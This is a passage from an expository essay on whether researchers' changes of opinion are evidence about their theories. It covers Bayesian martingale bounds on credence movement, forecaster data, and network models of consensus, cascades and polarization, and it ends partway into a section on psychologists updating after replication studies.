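While the person is still at p, the factor (2p − 1) is fixed and the expected value of q is p, so the expected value of the expression is zero. Adding up the steps extends the result to any length of time.

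Augenblick and Rabin illustrate the theorem with someone who watches two tosses of a fair coin and starts with a credence of 1/4 that both will land heads.

| Tosses | Credence in two heads | Movement |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, heads | 1/4 → 1/2 → 1 | 1/16 + 1/4 = 5/16 |
| Heads, tails | 1/4 → 1/2 → 0 | 1/16 + 1/4 = 5/16 |
| Tails, heads | 1/4 → 0 → 0 | 1/16 |
| Tails, tails | 1/4 → 0 → 0 | 1/16 |

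The four sequences are equally likely, so the expected movement is 3/16. The uncertainty starts at 1/4 × 3/4 = 3/16 and always ends at zero, so the expected reduction is also 3/16. The expected movement doesn't depend on how the news arrives. If someone revealed both tosses at once, the movement would be 9/16 a quarter of the time and 1/16 otherwise, which still averages 3/16.

Whenever the answer to a question will eventually be known, a coherent person whose current probability is p should expect a total movement of p(1 − p) by then.

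### Why sitting still proves little

A researcher who hasn't changed their mind in years may look dogmatic and still be updating coherently. Someone with a credence of 0.99 should expect total movement, measured as the sum of squared changes, of only 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099, about a twenty-fifth of what someone at 0.50 should expect. Most of that comes from an unlikely collapse in confidence. If a single decisive experiment is coming, the person at 0.99 has a 99 per cent chance of rising by 0.01, or 0.0001 when squared, and a 1 per cent chance of falling to zero, or about 0.98 when squared. Most coherent people this confident will look immovable, and the pattern of their updating cannot show whether their initial confidence was justified.

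Counting changes doesn't help much either. In a forum post, *You should update by +-1% on AI doom surprisingly frequently*, Thomas Kwa pointed out that a credence that starts at 0.50 and moves up or down one percentage point at a time will take 2,500 steps, on average, to reach certainty. From 0.99 the average is 99 steps, but as someone replied to Kwa, half the time the first step ends the process. Another objection in the replies was that evidence doesn't have to move a credence one point at a time. If the evidence all arrives at once, a coherent person's credence may hardly change for years.

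The fact that someone hasn't changed their mind is more informative when it covers many questions with known answers. Someone who gives each of 500 unrelated claims a probability of 0.99 should expect about five to prove false, and the chance that none does is less than 1 per cent. If none did, their probabilities were probably too cautious. If about five did, others can check whether the person changed their mind about those claims.

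### How far a coherent credence can swing

It is more promising to look for large reversals, because a coherent person should rarely make one. Suppose Dana has a credence of 0.10 in some other claim and decides to keep gathering evidence unless her credence reaches 0.90. Her expected credence at the end must still be 0.10. If r is the probability that she reaches 0.90, those cases contribute at least 0.90 × r to that average, and the other cases contribute at least zero. So 0.90 × r is at most 0.10, and r is at most one in nine, however much evidence she looks at.

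An example with 90 claims that all start at 0.10 illustrates the bound. If Dana is calibrated, nine of them are true. Nine in ten of the claims that reach 0.90 must be true, so at most ten can reach it, the nine true ones and one false one.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith states the general rule that nobody should think there is more than a 1 in x chance of their credence ever growing x-fold. A coherent person is never more than 50 per cent sure that their credence will double, or more than 10 per cent sure that it will rise tenfold. The rule also limits falls in credence, because a fall from 0.90 to 0.10 in one claim is a rise from 0.10 to 0.90 in the opposite claim. *Being Sure and Being Confident That You Won't Lose Confidence* (Pruss, 2016) used this to explain what it means to be sure of something. A coherent person whose credence is 0.9999 can be at least 99 per cent confident that it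 will never drop below 0.99.

Repeated reversals are rarer still. According to Denain and Steinhardt, the chance that a coherent person's credence crosses between 0.2 and 0.8 at least ten times is less than one in a million. Davis (2013), in *Bounding changes in probability over time*, calculated the exact maximum probability for swings of any size and number, without assuming that the observations are independent. Augenblick and Rabin's measure can also detect many middling changes. For someone who starts at 0.50, the probability of a total movement above 5 is at most 5 per cent, since a higher probability would push the expected movement above 0.25. Augenblick and Rabin later lower the cut-off from 5 to about 2.07 and suspect that the true figure is near 1.31.

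### Many people and one question

When researchers respond to the same evidence, a shift by a whole field may be no more suspicious under these bounds than a shift by one researcher. Suppose 200 researchers all go from 0.10 to 0.90 on the same question, and each had at most a one in nine chance of doing so. If they moved independently, the chance of all 200 doing it would be tiny. But they read the same journals and probably moved because of the same few results. If one experiment was going to move everybody or nobody, the chance that all 200 would move could be as high as one in nine, the same as for a single researcher.

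A one-in-nine event is weak evidence of a fault, especially if the observer chose the case because it was dramatic. If 90 fields each begin at 0.10 on some question, up to ten could reach 0.90 without anyone making a mistake, and people will remember those ten.

One person making the same move on many unrelated questions is much stronger evidence of faulty updating. If Dana goes from 0.10 to 0.90 on six questions out of ten, and the evidence on each is independent of the rest, the chance that a coherent updater would do this is at most about one in 3,800. She is either starting far too low or overreacting to what she reads. Testing how researchers update therefore requires each person's record on many questions, and adding more people who all answered the same question helps very little.

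### The test on 3,408 forecasters

Augenblick and Rabin had records of this kind for forecasters, though not for researchers judging disputes in their own fields. In a forecasting study between 2011 and 2014, volunteers recruited through scientific and professional societies, research centres and alumni associations estimated the probabilities of geopolitical events and were encouraged to update their estimates. The data cover 3,408 people and 291 events. Because forecasters usually stopped updating once an event was over, Augenblick and Rabin added the outcome to the end of each record. They also allowed for people responding to the same news about an event.

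The forecasters' credences moved about 20 per cent more than their uncertainty fell. Random error in the reported numbers probably doesn't explain this, because the errors would have to be implausibly large, with a standard deviation of about 13 percentage points for a credence of 0.50. Some forecasters also seem consistently more prone to excess movement than others. Those who showed a lot of it in the first half of a year tended to show a lot in the second, and the correlation was 0.71 among those who made an above-average number of forecasts.

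Bettors did better as a group. On the betting exchange Betfair, the probabilities implied by the odds during sports matches moved only about 5 per cent more than they should have, and about 1 per cent more after Augenblick and Rabin removed very small trades. If the same is true of research fields, a field's average opinion could look coherent while many of its researchers overreact.

The direction of a person's score gives a clue to what they are doing wrong. Augenblick and Rabin consider four biases: treating new evidence as stronger than it is, treating it as weaker than it is, relying too little on the starting credence, and relying too much on it. In Dana's test, where she starts at 0.20, each bias leads to the wrong credence.

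| How the person updates | After a negative result | After a positive result | Average | Movement compared with uncertainty reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherently | 0.06 | 0.50 | 0.20 | Equal |
| Overreacts to the result | 0.02 | 0.80 | 0.27 | Too much |
| Underreacts to the result | 0.11 | 0.33 | 0.18 | Too little |
| Neglects the starting credence | 0.11 | 0.67 | 0.29 | Too much |
| Exaggerates the starting credence (confirmation bias) | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.07 | Too little |

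The averages explain the last column. Movement is excessive when a person's credences tend to move back towards 0.50, where uncertainty is greatest, and too small when they tend to move away from it. This also means that the test can't detect a bias in moves that start at 0.50. For example, someone who always went from 0.50 to 0.75, whatever the evidence, would pass until the outcomes came in.

A single figure such as 20 per cent can hide opposite errors. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, gave 500 people evidence of 16 different strengths. People treated the weakest evidence as about twice as strong as it was, and underreacted to strong evidence. Share-option prices similarly moved too much when the outcome was months away, and either too little or about the right amount in the last two weeks. If researchers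 do the same, they will overreact to a run of minor papers and underreact to a decisive experiment, and the two errors will partly cancel out in their scores.

Few researchers have recorded enough dated credences for anyone to apply the test to them. Augenblick and Rabin advise against using it unless the total movement in the data is at least 3. A person who starts each question at 0.50 would need about 12 questions with known answers to reach that level. Someone who starts at 0.99 would need about 300, so the most confident holdouts are the hardest to test.

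### The dispute over steady drift

Another complaint is that someone whose credence creeps in one direction for years should have jumped straight to where it was heading, if they could see the trend. Carlsmith cites the slogan "just update all the way, bro", from a tweet by the AI researcher Connor Leahy, and thinks it can easily lead people astray. The changes a coherent person expects in their credence must average zero, but a rise can still be more likely than a fall, or the reverse. Someone who is 99 per cent sure who won an election, and is about to open the newspaper, should be 99 per cent sure that their credence is about to rise. They can't raise it in advance, because there is a 1 per cent chance that it will fall to zero.

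Questions with a deadline produce this kind of drift week after week. Suppose a volcano has a 2 per cent chance of erupting in any week, and a forecaster must estimate the chance that it erupts in the next ten. The right credence is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 0.183. After a quiet week only nine remain, and the credence falls to 0.166. An eruption would raise it to 1. The expected credence after one week is 0.98 × 0.166 + 0.02 × 1 = 0.183, so the forecast is coherent even though it has a 98 per cent chance of falling. After five quiet weeks it is 0.096, and after nine it is 0.02. The chance that it falls ten times in a row is 82 per cent.

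Going to zero at the start would have been a worse forecast, though an onlooker who saw those ten falls might recommend it. Over 100 such volcanoes, a forecaster who did this would miss about 18 eruptions. A common measure of accuracy is the average squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, counting an eruption as 1 and no eruption as 0, so lower scores are better. A forecaster who starts at 0.183 can expect a score of about 0.15, while one who starts at zero can expect 0.18.

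The same example shows why a single record can never fail Augenblick and Rabin's test for moving too little, however small its changes. In the ten quiet weeks the total movement is only about 0.003, compared with an expected 0.149, because most of the expected movement comes from the cases in which there is an eruption. Any rule that failed people for moving so little would wrongly fail this forecaster 82 per cent of the time. Augenblick and Rabin prove that, from any starting credence, some process of this kind makes the total movement as small as anyone likes, with a probability of at least one half. They can set a lower limit only by combining many records. For 200 questions that start at 0.50, the total should fall between 14.6 and 85.4 with 95 per cent probability, but for 20 questions their method gives no lower limit. The limit on large reversals still applies when the steps are small,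 so a move from 0.05 to 0.95 has at most a 1 in 19 chance of happening.

Credence can be more likely to drift one way than the other even without a deadline. Dana, whose credence is 0.20, has a 68 per cent chance of getting a negative result and becoming surer that the hypothesis is false. In general, people should expect new evidence to favour what they already think is likely. A fall in Dana's credence is some evidence against the hypothesis, because a negative result is four times as probable if the hypothesis is false, but it is no evidence that she updates badly.

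A coherent person can even expect to become more confident in something they think is false. In an example that Carlsmith takes from Katja Grace, someone in a boat thinks there is an 80 per cent chance of a waterfall two miles downstream, and a 10 per cent chance that any waterfall is big enough to kill them. Their credence in dying is therefore 8 per cent. If there is no waterfall, a sign one mile downstream will say so. The boater will probably see no sign and raise their credence to 10 per cent, though they will still expect to survive. The 20 per cent chance of a fall from 8 per cent to zero balances the likely rise of two points.

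Carlsmith is concerned with people whose drift has no such excuse. Some of them expect AI systems to improve quickly and say they are not worried, then become much more worried each time a better system arrives on schedule. In 2021, he put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2070 at 5 per cent and the chance of sufficiently advanced AI by then at 65 per cent. Together these implied that he would put the danger at only about 8 per cent if such systems did arrive. When he imagined facing one, he realised that he would be far more frightened than that. By his own account, he therefore expected his future credence to be higher on average than his present one, which the martingale property forbids.

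The forum post *Somewhat against "just update all the way"* also accepts that changing one's mind all at once is sometimes right. If someone doubts a claim only because of one specific obstacle and that obstacle disappears, they should drop the doubt immediately rather than gradually. But outsiders rarely know enough about another person's reasons to tell whether this has happened.

One reply to that post points out that steady drift can also come from counting the same evidence again with each new convert. Suppose an onlooker starts at 0.20 and treats each of five conversions as independent evidence with a likelihood ratio of 2. Their credence climbs to 0.33, 0.50, 0.67, 0.80 and 0.89. If all five researchers converted because of one experiment with a ratio of 4, the onlooker should have stopped at 0.50. The steady climb is a sign of a mistake in this case, but updating all the way would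 make the mistake worse.

To tell sound drift from unsound, an onlooker can ask what would have moved the person the other way, and how likely they thought it was. The volcano forecaster can answer that each week there was a 2 per cent chance of a jump of more than 80 points. Pruss (2023) proved that a coherent person who updates in separate steps can never be certain that their credence will rise above its present level, so they must always allow for some such surprise. Over many questions, the surprises must also occur about as often as the person's forecasts imply.

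### When people break the rule for good reasons

Someone who notices that an old credence was far too low has to choose between looking consistent and correcting it. Carlsmith more than doubled his estimate of 5 per cent soon after publishing it. At 5 per cent, he should have thought a rise that large less than 50 per cent likely, and he doubts that new evidence explains all of it. He recommends just saying "oops". A sudden jump can show that something was wrong with a person's credences, but the error may have been in the old credence, and the jump may correct it. Criticising people for such jumps gives them a reason to keep their mistaken credences.

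Some philosophers think the martingale requirement is too strict. Dorst (2023), in *Rational Polarization*, argues that it fails when evidence is ambiguous, meaning that a person can't be sure how to respond to it rationally. In one of his examples, a student who is undecided about whether guns increase safety can predict which way their opinion will shift at a liberal college. A standard Bayesian would have to call this irrational, but Dorst thinks it need not be. He points out that the standard rules also imply that rational people are always sure they have been rational, when people often have good reason to be unsure.

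*Contra Kevin Dorst's Rational Polarization* defends the usual rule. A natural defence is that if the student expects to hear good arguments at college, they have a reason to move a little now, and if they expect only social pressure, they should plan to discount its effect later. This is sensible advice when the student can tell arguments from pressure, but in Dorst's cases people can't be sure they are responding rationally. Evidence in research disputes is often ambiguous in this way, so an onlooker shouldn't treat a small predictable shift as proof of bad reasoning, even if it counts as such under the standard theory.

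### A coherent person with a bad prior

The most serious limit of this approach is that it checks whether a person's credences fit together, which they can do even when the starting point is bad. Augenblick and Rabin simulated people who updated flawlessly but started at 0.60 when the correct prior was 0.50. With 100 records, the movement test flagged these people 6 per cent of the time, hardly more than its intended false-alarm rate of 5 per cent. With as many records, it caught a moderate confirmation bias essentially every time. A simpler test for drift in one direction did better on the bad prior, but still missed it about half the time.

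A very extreme prior is easier to expose, but only if strong evidence arrives and the person accepts it. Someone whose credence rises from 0.001 to 0.50 has made a change that they initially gave at most a 1 in 500 chance. A person who never reads the other side's papers avoids being exposed this way. Augenblick and Rabin point out that people who miss or ignore a piece of evidence still satisfy the theorem, because their credences match those of a coherent person who never received it.

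People who consistently misread evidence can still update coherently. *Belief Updating without Complete Trust* (2026) reviews a standard result in economics and explains that anyone who acts on each piece of news as they had planned to counts as a Bayesian with their own, possibly mistaken, view of how the evidence arises. A researcher convinced that a rival laboratory's results are worthless can therefore ignore all of them and remain coherent. *Dynamic Choices and Common Learning* (2021) similarly concludes that any beliefs that explain a finite set of choices could have come from Bayesian updating, so in that setting no finite record of choices can show that people update in some other way.

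A forecaster can also be calibrated without being coherent. Augenblick and Rabin describe someone who forgets all earlier evidence and reports only what the latest piece suggests. This person can be well calibrated, but they fail the movement test badly because their credence never stops jumping around.

Two people in an unresolved dispute can both update well and still be far apart. The two researchers who gave a result the same weight, for example, had started at probabilities of 0.50 and 0.02, and the way they updated doesn't show which of them started closer to the truth.

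## The view that opinion moves for social reasons

Researchers get much of their evidence from each other, so even those who update sensibly can hold credences that depend on whom they talk to. People who distrust arguments from converts therefore argue that a field can agree, split into camps or keep an old theory whichever side is right. Careers and prestige may add to the effect, but the argument doesn't depend on them. Its best support comes from mathematical models in which everyone is honest and nobody gains from being wrong.

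### Agreement by averaging

The statistician Morris DeGroot published one of the simplest models in 1974. In each round, everyone replaces their opinion with a weighted average of their own opinion and other people's. For example, researcher A might start with a credence of 0.9 in some theory and researcher B with a credence of 0.3. A gives a weight of 0.9 to A's own opinion and 0.1 to B's, while B weights the two equally.

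| Round | A | B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.900 | 0.300 | 0.600 |
| 1 | 0.840 | 0.600 | 0.240 |
| 2 | 0.816 | 0.720 | 0.096 |
| 3 | 0.806 | 0.768 | 0.038 |
| Eventually | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |

In each round, B moves halfway toward A's opinion and A moves a tenth of the way toward B's. A starts at 0.9 and B at 0.3, and they converge on 0.8, though neither has seen any new evidence. An onlooker would call B a convert. If their starting opinions had been swapped, they would have converged on 0.4 and B would have converted the other way, because the outcome is always closer to the starting opinion of the person who listens less.

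In *Opinion Dynamics and Bounded Confidence*, Hegselmann and Krause give a general condition for agreement. If the weights stay fixed and every two people both give some weight to the same person, who can be one of the two, the group approaches a consensus from any starting opinions. Agreement can fail if people listen to each other less and less. Suppose A stays at 0.9 and B starts at 0.3. If B gives A's opinion a weight of 1/2 in the first round, then 1/3, then 1/4 and so on, B still approaches 0.9. But if the weights are 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, B levels off at 0.6. To an onlooker, B would seem to have found the case for the theory only half convincing, when the real cause was how quickly the weights shrank.

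Averaging also gives well-connected people too much influence, because others count their opinions again in every round. Suppose a laboratory head talks to four colleagues who don't talk to each other. If everyone takes a plain average of their own opinion and the opinions they hear in each round, the head's starting opinion gets 5/13 of the weight in the final consensus and each colleague's gets 2/13. Zollman (2025), in *Beliefs and Social Networks*, reviews laboratory tests of this prediction. In two experiments, group estimates shifted towards the first guesses of the best-connected people. In another, people failed to discount repeated information, but averaging could not explain the results of the group as a whole.

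The model may fit specialists less well than other people. Noah Friedkin, a sociologist who has tested similar models on groups, told UC Santa Barbara that people who know a topic well are unlikely to be swayed, but that charisma or authority can outweigh expertise among people who don't know the topic well.

If a field works like this, its members' agreement is no evidence about the theory, because they would have agreed whether it was true or false. The credence they settle on is some evidence, since it blends their initial views, but an onlooker would learn more from knowing what each of them thought before they talked.

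### The tenth convert

In DeGroot's model, researchers tell each other their credences. But often people see only which side a colleague has taken, and this can start an information cascade. In a cascade, people decide one after another, and from some point on they all copy those before them, whatever their own evidence suggests. Zollman illustrates this with people who privately draw marbles from a bag and then take turns announcing which colour they think is more common.

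The same thing can happen with conversions. Suppose ten researchers decide in turn whether to adopt a new theory. Each starts with a credence of 0.50 and runs a private test that gives the right answer 70 per cent of the time. If the evidence leaves them exactly undecided, they follow their own test.

The first researcher's test favours the theory, so she adopts it. The second can infer her result from her decision. His test also favours the theory, so he adopts it too. If his test had gone against it, the two results would have cancelled out and he would have followed his own, so everyone can tell that both tests were favourable. The third researcher's test goes against the theory, but the two earlier results outweigh hers, so her credence is 0.70 and she adopts the theory anyway. Since she would have done so whatever her test showed, the fourth researcher learns nothing from her decision.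 He is in the same position as she was, and so is everyone after him.

The tenth conversion therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1. All ten together have the same likelihood ratio as the first two, (0.7/0.3)², or about 5.4. Ten independent conversions would have a ratio of (0.7/0.3)¹⁰, or about 4,800.

Cascades are right more often than not. In this example, about 84 per cent of long queues would settle on the right answer. But cascades leave most of the evidence unused. If the researchers had pooled their ten results and gone with the majority, they would have been wrong only 5 per cent of the time and tied another 10 per cent.

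A refusal late in the queue can be stronger evidence than all the conversions before it. If some researchers have stronger tests, and the tenth reasons correctly but still declines to convert, her own evidence must have been at least 5.4 to 1 against the theory, which is enough to cancel everything the first nine decisions revealed. Zollman notes that the group will eventually reach the truth if there is always some chance that a person gets evidence strong enough to outweigh all the earlier decisions.

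Real people don't follow this reasoning exactly. In the experiments Zollman reviews, groups wasted information much as the theory predicts, but some people trusted their own evidence when they should have followed the others, which helped everyone who decided after them. People also treated late decisions as informative when they were not, and did not always break a cascade when given evidence strong enough to justify it. A late refusal may therefore reflect only stubbornness. Whether the converts have published their data matters more, because a cascade requires people to see each other's decisions without the evidence behind them. An onlooker who can count ten separate results doesn't have to guess how much evidence the tenth conversion adds.

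### Camps that stop listening

Hegselmann and Krause changed DeGroot's model so that each person averages only the opinions within a fixed distance of their own. They call this bounded confidence. In one set of simulations, 625 people started with random opinions between 0 and 1. When people listened to anyone whose opinion was within 0.25 of their own, they all came to agree. At 0.15 they formed two camps, and at 0.01 they ended up with 38 different opinions.

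A group of six people can show how a split happens. Their opinions start at 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1, and each person listens to anyone up to 0.2 away. The people at the two ends have neighbours on only one side, so they move inwards, and after four rounds the six are at 0.23, 0.29, 0.42, 0.58, 0.71 and 0.77. The outermost people are now close enough to influence the middle two, who move apart to 0.38 and 0.62. The middle two were the only link between the halves of the group, and they are now too far apart to influence each other. One round later there are two camps of three, at 0.33 and 0.67, where they remain. Hegselmann and Krause found that five people spaced 0.2 apart would have come to agree.

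Hegselmann (2023), in *Bounded Confidence Revisited*, accepts that the original analysis was wrong to suggest that wider listening brings steadily more agreement, and that the transitions are "wild, chaotic and non-monotonic". Slightly more open-minded people can therefore end up more divided, so an onlooker can't even use the number of camps to judge how closed-minded a field is.

Nothing in this model connects opinions to the world. Hegselmann and Krause (2006), in *Truth and Cognitive Division of Labour*, added a pull towards the truth to represent whatever people can find out for themselves:

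next opinion = (1 − a) × average of nearby opinions + a × truth

There is a proof that if everyone is pulled toward the truth, however slightly, they all reach it under fairly weak conditions. Sometimes a single truth-seeker is enough to lead everyone to the truth. Kurz and Rambau (2014) proved that, under mild assumptions, all the truth-seekers reach the truth even when others in the group have no pull toward it and distract them.

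Suppose the theory is true, so the truth is 1, and the six people in the example are pulled towards it by 5 per cent each round after splitting into camps. The lower camp passes 0.5 after six rounds, and after ten the camps are close enough to listen to each other again. For those ten rounds the field looks as divided as it would with no pull, except that both camps are moving in the same direction. Averaging can't do this, because it never moves two settled camps and never carries anyone past the most extreme opinion in the group. An onlooker who sees rival camps shifting the same way can infer that something from outside is moving them. That may be evidence, although a funding body that rewarded one answer would have the same effect.

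### Researchers who run their own experiments

It is generous to assume that opinion moves steadily towards the truth, since researchers have to choose what to test and can give up on a good theory too early. *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (Zollman 2007) gives an example in which four medical researchers compare a new treatment with an old one whose success rate they already know. Their credences that the new treatment is better are 0.33, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.66. Only the last two think it is better, so only they try it. It is better, but both get slightly discouraging results, each 1.5 times as probable if the new treatment is worse than if it is better. The four share these results and update correctly, to 0.18, 0.30, 0.32 and 0.46. All four now prefer the old treatment, so nobody tests the new one again and the mistake is permanent.

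The researcher who began at 0.66 would have stayed at 0.56 if she had known only her own result, and would then have run another trial and perhaps discovered the error. Zollman simulated small communities to see whether this happens generally. Researchers either shared results with everyone or were arranged in a ring and heard only from the two people beside them. The rings were more likely to settle on the better treatment but took much longer, because a run of unlucky results misled only a few people at a time and good results spread just as slowly. Among all possible networks of six people, those with fewer connections were generally more reliable.

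*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) found that this holds only when the question is very hard. Zollman had used success rates of 50 and 50.1 per cent. With ten researchers, each treating 1,000 patients per round, the ring's advantage fell below two percentage points when the better treatment succeeded 51 per cent of the time, and vanished at 52.5 per cent. Large communities also gained little from sparse communication, even at Zollman's original success rates. With 100 researchers, full sharing led to the right answer 99.12 per cent of the time in an average of 20 rounds. The ring was right every time but needed 1,977 rounds.

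Rosenstock and colleagues conclude that people should worry less about researchers in real fields communicating too much. That is fair for research in general. But questions that have divided specialists for years are probably harder than most, so the narrow range of conditions in which too much communication does harm may cover a good share of the disputes that onlookers ask about. In a small field with noisy data, quick agreement deserves less trust than slow agreement.

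The conclusion researchers agree on matters even more than how fast they reached it. Suppose a community abandons a new treatment 15 per cent of the time if it is better than the old one, and always abandons it eventually if it is worse, because those who use it find out. If everyone has settled on the old treatment, the likelihood ratio in its favour is 1/0.15, or about 6.7. If everyone has become almost certain after many trials that the new one is better, the evidence is close to conclusive, because the treatment kept working. Agreement to drop a theory is therefore weaker evidence than agreement to adopt one. The lack of later converts back to a dropped theory adds little if nobody is testing it.

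### Honest researchers who distrust each other

In Zollman's communities, everyone takes their colleagues' data at face value. O'Connor and Weatherall (2017), in *Scientific Polarization*, changed this. Their researchers also choose between a familiar option and a new one that is in fact better, and they share honest data with everyone, but they trust a colleague's data less the further that colleague's credence is from their own. The listener's new credence is

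c × (credence if the data are real) + (1 − c) × (credence if they are not)

where c is the listener's confidence that the data are real. When the two researchers agree, c is 1, and the formula becomes ordinary Bayesian updating. As their credences move apart, c falls until it equals the probability the listener already gave to such data. At that point the report changes nothing. A number m sets how quickly trust runs out. If m is 2, people ignore anyone whose credence is at least 0.5 away from theirs.

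In one of their examples, a researcher with a credence of 0.60 tests the new option ten times and gets seven successes. The success rate is 0.6 if the option is better and 0.4 if it is worse, so the researcher's credence rises to 0.88. A colleague's credence of 0.30 would rise to 0.68 if the colleague fully trusted the result, but with m set at 2 it rises only to 0.45. The gap between their credences grows from 0.30 to 0.43, so the colleague will give the researcher's next result even less weight.

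Someone who starts at 0.20 does worse. With full trust, they would rise to 0.56 and start testing the new option. With m at 2, they rise only to 0.27, which leaves them 0.61 away from the colleague with the data. They will ignore everything that colleague reports unless the gap narrows again, and they won't run their own tests because they still think the new option is worse.

Without distrust, every simulated community reached a consensus. With distrust, 40 per cent of communities agreed on the truth, 10 per cent agreed on the wrong answer, and 50 per cent split permanently, across all the settings O'Connor and Weatherall tried. These percentages depend on the settings they chose, but splits were common across a wide range of them. Even when distrust was too weak to cause a permanent split (m = 1), consensus took two or three times as long. *Ignorance in Social Networks* (2023) also found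 that, in variants of this model, communities take longer to reach the truth when people discount each other's evidence.

This is a serious problem for anyone who treats a stubborn minority as a sign that the evidence is weak, because the holdouts here have access to all the evidence and want to get the right answer. The split still offers a clue, because if the new option were worse, its supporters would eventually abandon it after seeing the results of their own tests. Their continued confidence is therefore good evidence for the idea if they keep testing it, but its rejection by people who haven't tested it is hardly evidence at all.

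The clue is less useful when both sides do research. O'Connor and Weatherall apply their model to the dispute over chronic Lyme disease. Some doctors think the infection can outlast a short course of antibiotics and treat it for much longer, but most disagree. Each side distrusts the other's work, as in the model, but the sceptics have not ignored the question and can cite randomised trials that found no benefit from long-term antibiotics. The model explains how such a dispute could last among people who all want to help patients, but it does not show who is right.

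Distrust can also be sensible. The tobacco industry set up a research committee that selectively shared misleading results. O'Connor and Weatherall describe another model in which a community does better when its members can learn to discount a biased source. They suggest that researchers could be wary of sources whose data persistently differ from most others', instead of distrusting people for their opinions. For Lyme disease, they propose a review by independent researchers that both sides might trust.

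### Slow revision after the evidence changes

People who have accumulated a lot of evidence for an old theory should be slow to leave it, though a long delay also looks like stubbornness. *Can Network Models of Science Do Without Pluralist Agents?* (Hallgren, Hyland and Albarracin, 2026) models this with two eighteenth-century theories of burning. The phlogiston theory held that burning things release a substance and should lose mass, while the oxygen theory held that they take in oxygen and can gain mass.

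Sixteen simulated researchers share everything and observe how much material burns, how much gas it takes up and how its mass changes. For the first 80 rounds, mass falls, and the community comes to favour phlogiston. Then mass starts to rise. The researchers take time to switch, because the new observations first have to outweigh the accumulated support for phlogiston. Each of them is unsure for a while, then becomes confident in oxygen.

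A simpler calculation shows how long such a delay can be. Suppose a researcher starts undecided and sees 80 results, each favouring phlogiston by a ratio of 1.1. The odds are then about 2,000 to 1 in favour of phlogiston. If every later result favours oxygen by the same ratio, the researcher's credence in phlogiston is still 0.98 after 40 of them and reaches 0.50 only after 80. It falls from 0.90 to 0.10 between about the 57th and the 103rd of these later results. An onlooker would see a long refusal to change position followed by a sudden conversion, though the researcher gave every result the same weight.

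A second experiment shows another way that camps can form. Half the researchers could see only gas uptake and the other half only mass change. When they told each other only what they expected to observe under each theory, the first half came to prefer phlogiston and the second oxygen. When they also shared how strongly they favoured each theory, both groups settled on oxygen. In a third experiment, four well-informed researchers persuaded twenty who had only weak evidence, but only if the four shared their support for the theory. Following the better-informed was the quickest way to the truth in this case, so an onlooker would be wrong to count it against the theory that the twenty converted by following others.

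The model leaves out much of what made the real dispute difficult. Hallgren and colleagues gave the simulated researchers both theories at the start, and none of them invents a theory, chooses an experiment or reports selectively. The behaviour of burning things also changes partway through the simulation, which it did not do in the eighteenth century. The delay is still a reason to ask, before calling someone a holdout, how much evidence that person had for the old view and which of the new results they have seen.

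### Which model fits a real field?

These results show only that a mechanism could produce agreement, division or delay, not that it did so in any particular field. Rosenstock and colleagues, who work with such models themselves, describe the match with real communities as "loose at best" and say that nobody has a good sense of which communities fit which model. Zollman adds that many of the models' large-scale predictions remain untested. Laboratory experiments can rearrange who talks to whom among five or ten people, but hardly among thousands.

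Finding out which model fits a real field would require dated records of what researchers believed before they heard from their colleagues, what evidence each had seen, whose opinions reached them and how much weight they gave those opinions. Histories of how opinion changed in real fields have seldom drawn on such records. Without them, the same list of conversions could come from averaging, from a cascade or from ten people who each examined the data.

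The objection is weaker than it looks, because even an unlikely mechanism can reduce the value of conversions as evidence. In the earlier example, ten conversions in a row favoured the theory by about 4,800 to 1 if the researchers decided independently and by 5.4 to 1 if each saw the earlier decisions. If an onlooker thinks there is only a 1 per cent chance that they saw each other's decisions, ten conversions out of ten have a probability of about 0.033 if the theory is true and 0.0009 if it is false, a ratio of only 36 to 1. Ten researchers will almost never be misled independently, so if the theory is false, a cascade is by far the most likely explanation for ten conversions. At a 10 per cent chance of a cascade, the ratio is 8 to 1.

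Even if a cascade were certain, the conversions would still favour the theory by a likelihood ratio of 5.4, enough to raise a credence of 0.50 to 0.84. To reduce the ratio to 1, a sceptic would need to show that the first two researchers also converted for reasons unrelated to whether the theory was true.

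## Whether researchers move when new data arrive

The case for listening to converts depends on researchers abandoning false theories more readily than true ones. New data are the most obvious reason they could do so, but only if they don't ignore the data or read every result as support for what they already thought.

### Psychologists before and after replication

Psychology is a good place to test this, because large teams of laboratories have repeated many of its published experiments and found only some of the original effects. McDiarmid (2021), in *Psychologists Substantially (but Insufficiently) Update Their Beliefs After Replication Evidence*, tracked the opinions of 1,096 psychologists while several of these replications were under way. Each psychologist read about up to three original experiments. For each one, they estimated the size of the effect, measured as the difference between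 two groups' averages in standard deviations, and the probability that it was more than trivial. Anything below 0.1 counted as trivial. Between a year and eighteen months later, the psychologists read the replication results and answered again, without being reminded of their first answers.

McDiarmid compared the second answers with a Bayesian benchmark, the probability each person should have reached from their own starting point. A person's initial best guess and how sure they were that the effect exceeded a given size define a bell curve over possible effect sizes, and the replication's result and standard error define another. The benchmark combines the two curves, giving more weight to the narrower one. In one example, someone's best guess is 0.25 and they are 85 per cent sure the effect is above 0.1, which implies a standard deviation of about 0.145. The replication then finds an effect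 of 0.05, with a standard error of 0.05.

weight of the person's first opinion = 1 / 0.145² ≈ 48

weight of the replication = 1 / 0.05² = 400

new best guess = (48 × 0.25 + 400 × 0.05) / 448 ≈ 0.07

The combined curve gives a 27 per cent chance that the effect is above 0.1, so this person's confidence should drop from 85 per cent to 27.

McDiarmid also asked some of the psychologists, chosen at random, to predict how they would respond to possible results. The table gives the average probabilities, in per cent.

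| Direction the benchmark required | Before | Their own prediction | After | Benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Down | 63 | 31 | 28 | 5 |
| Up | 68 | 70 | 80 | 97 |

The psychologists changed their beliefs at least as much as they had predicted, but they moved only about 60 per cent of the way to the benchmark when it was below their starting belief and 40 per cent when it was above. Someone whose confidence that the effect was real fell from 63 to 28 per cent treated the replication as evidence of about 4 to 1 against the effect, compared with about 31 to 1 under the benchmark.

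For an onlooker, the direction of the change in belief matters more than its shortfall. The average psychologist went from believing in an effect to doubting it when the data went against it, and became more confident in it when the data supported it. Which side psychologists ended up on therefore depended heavily on the results, which is necessary for conversions to count as evidence.

### How much to trust a replication

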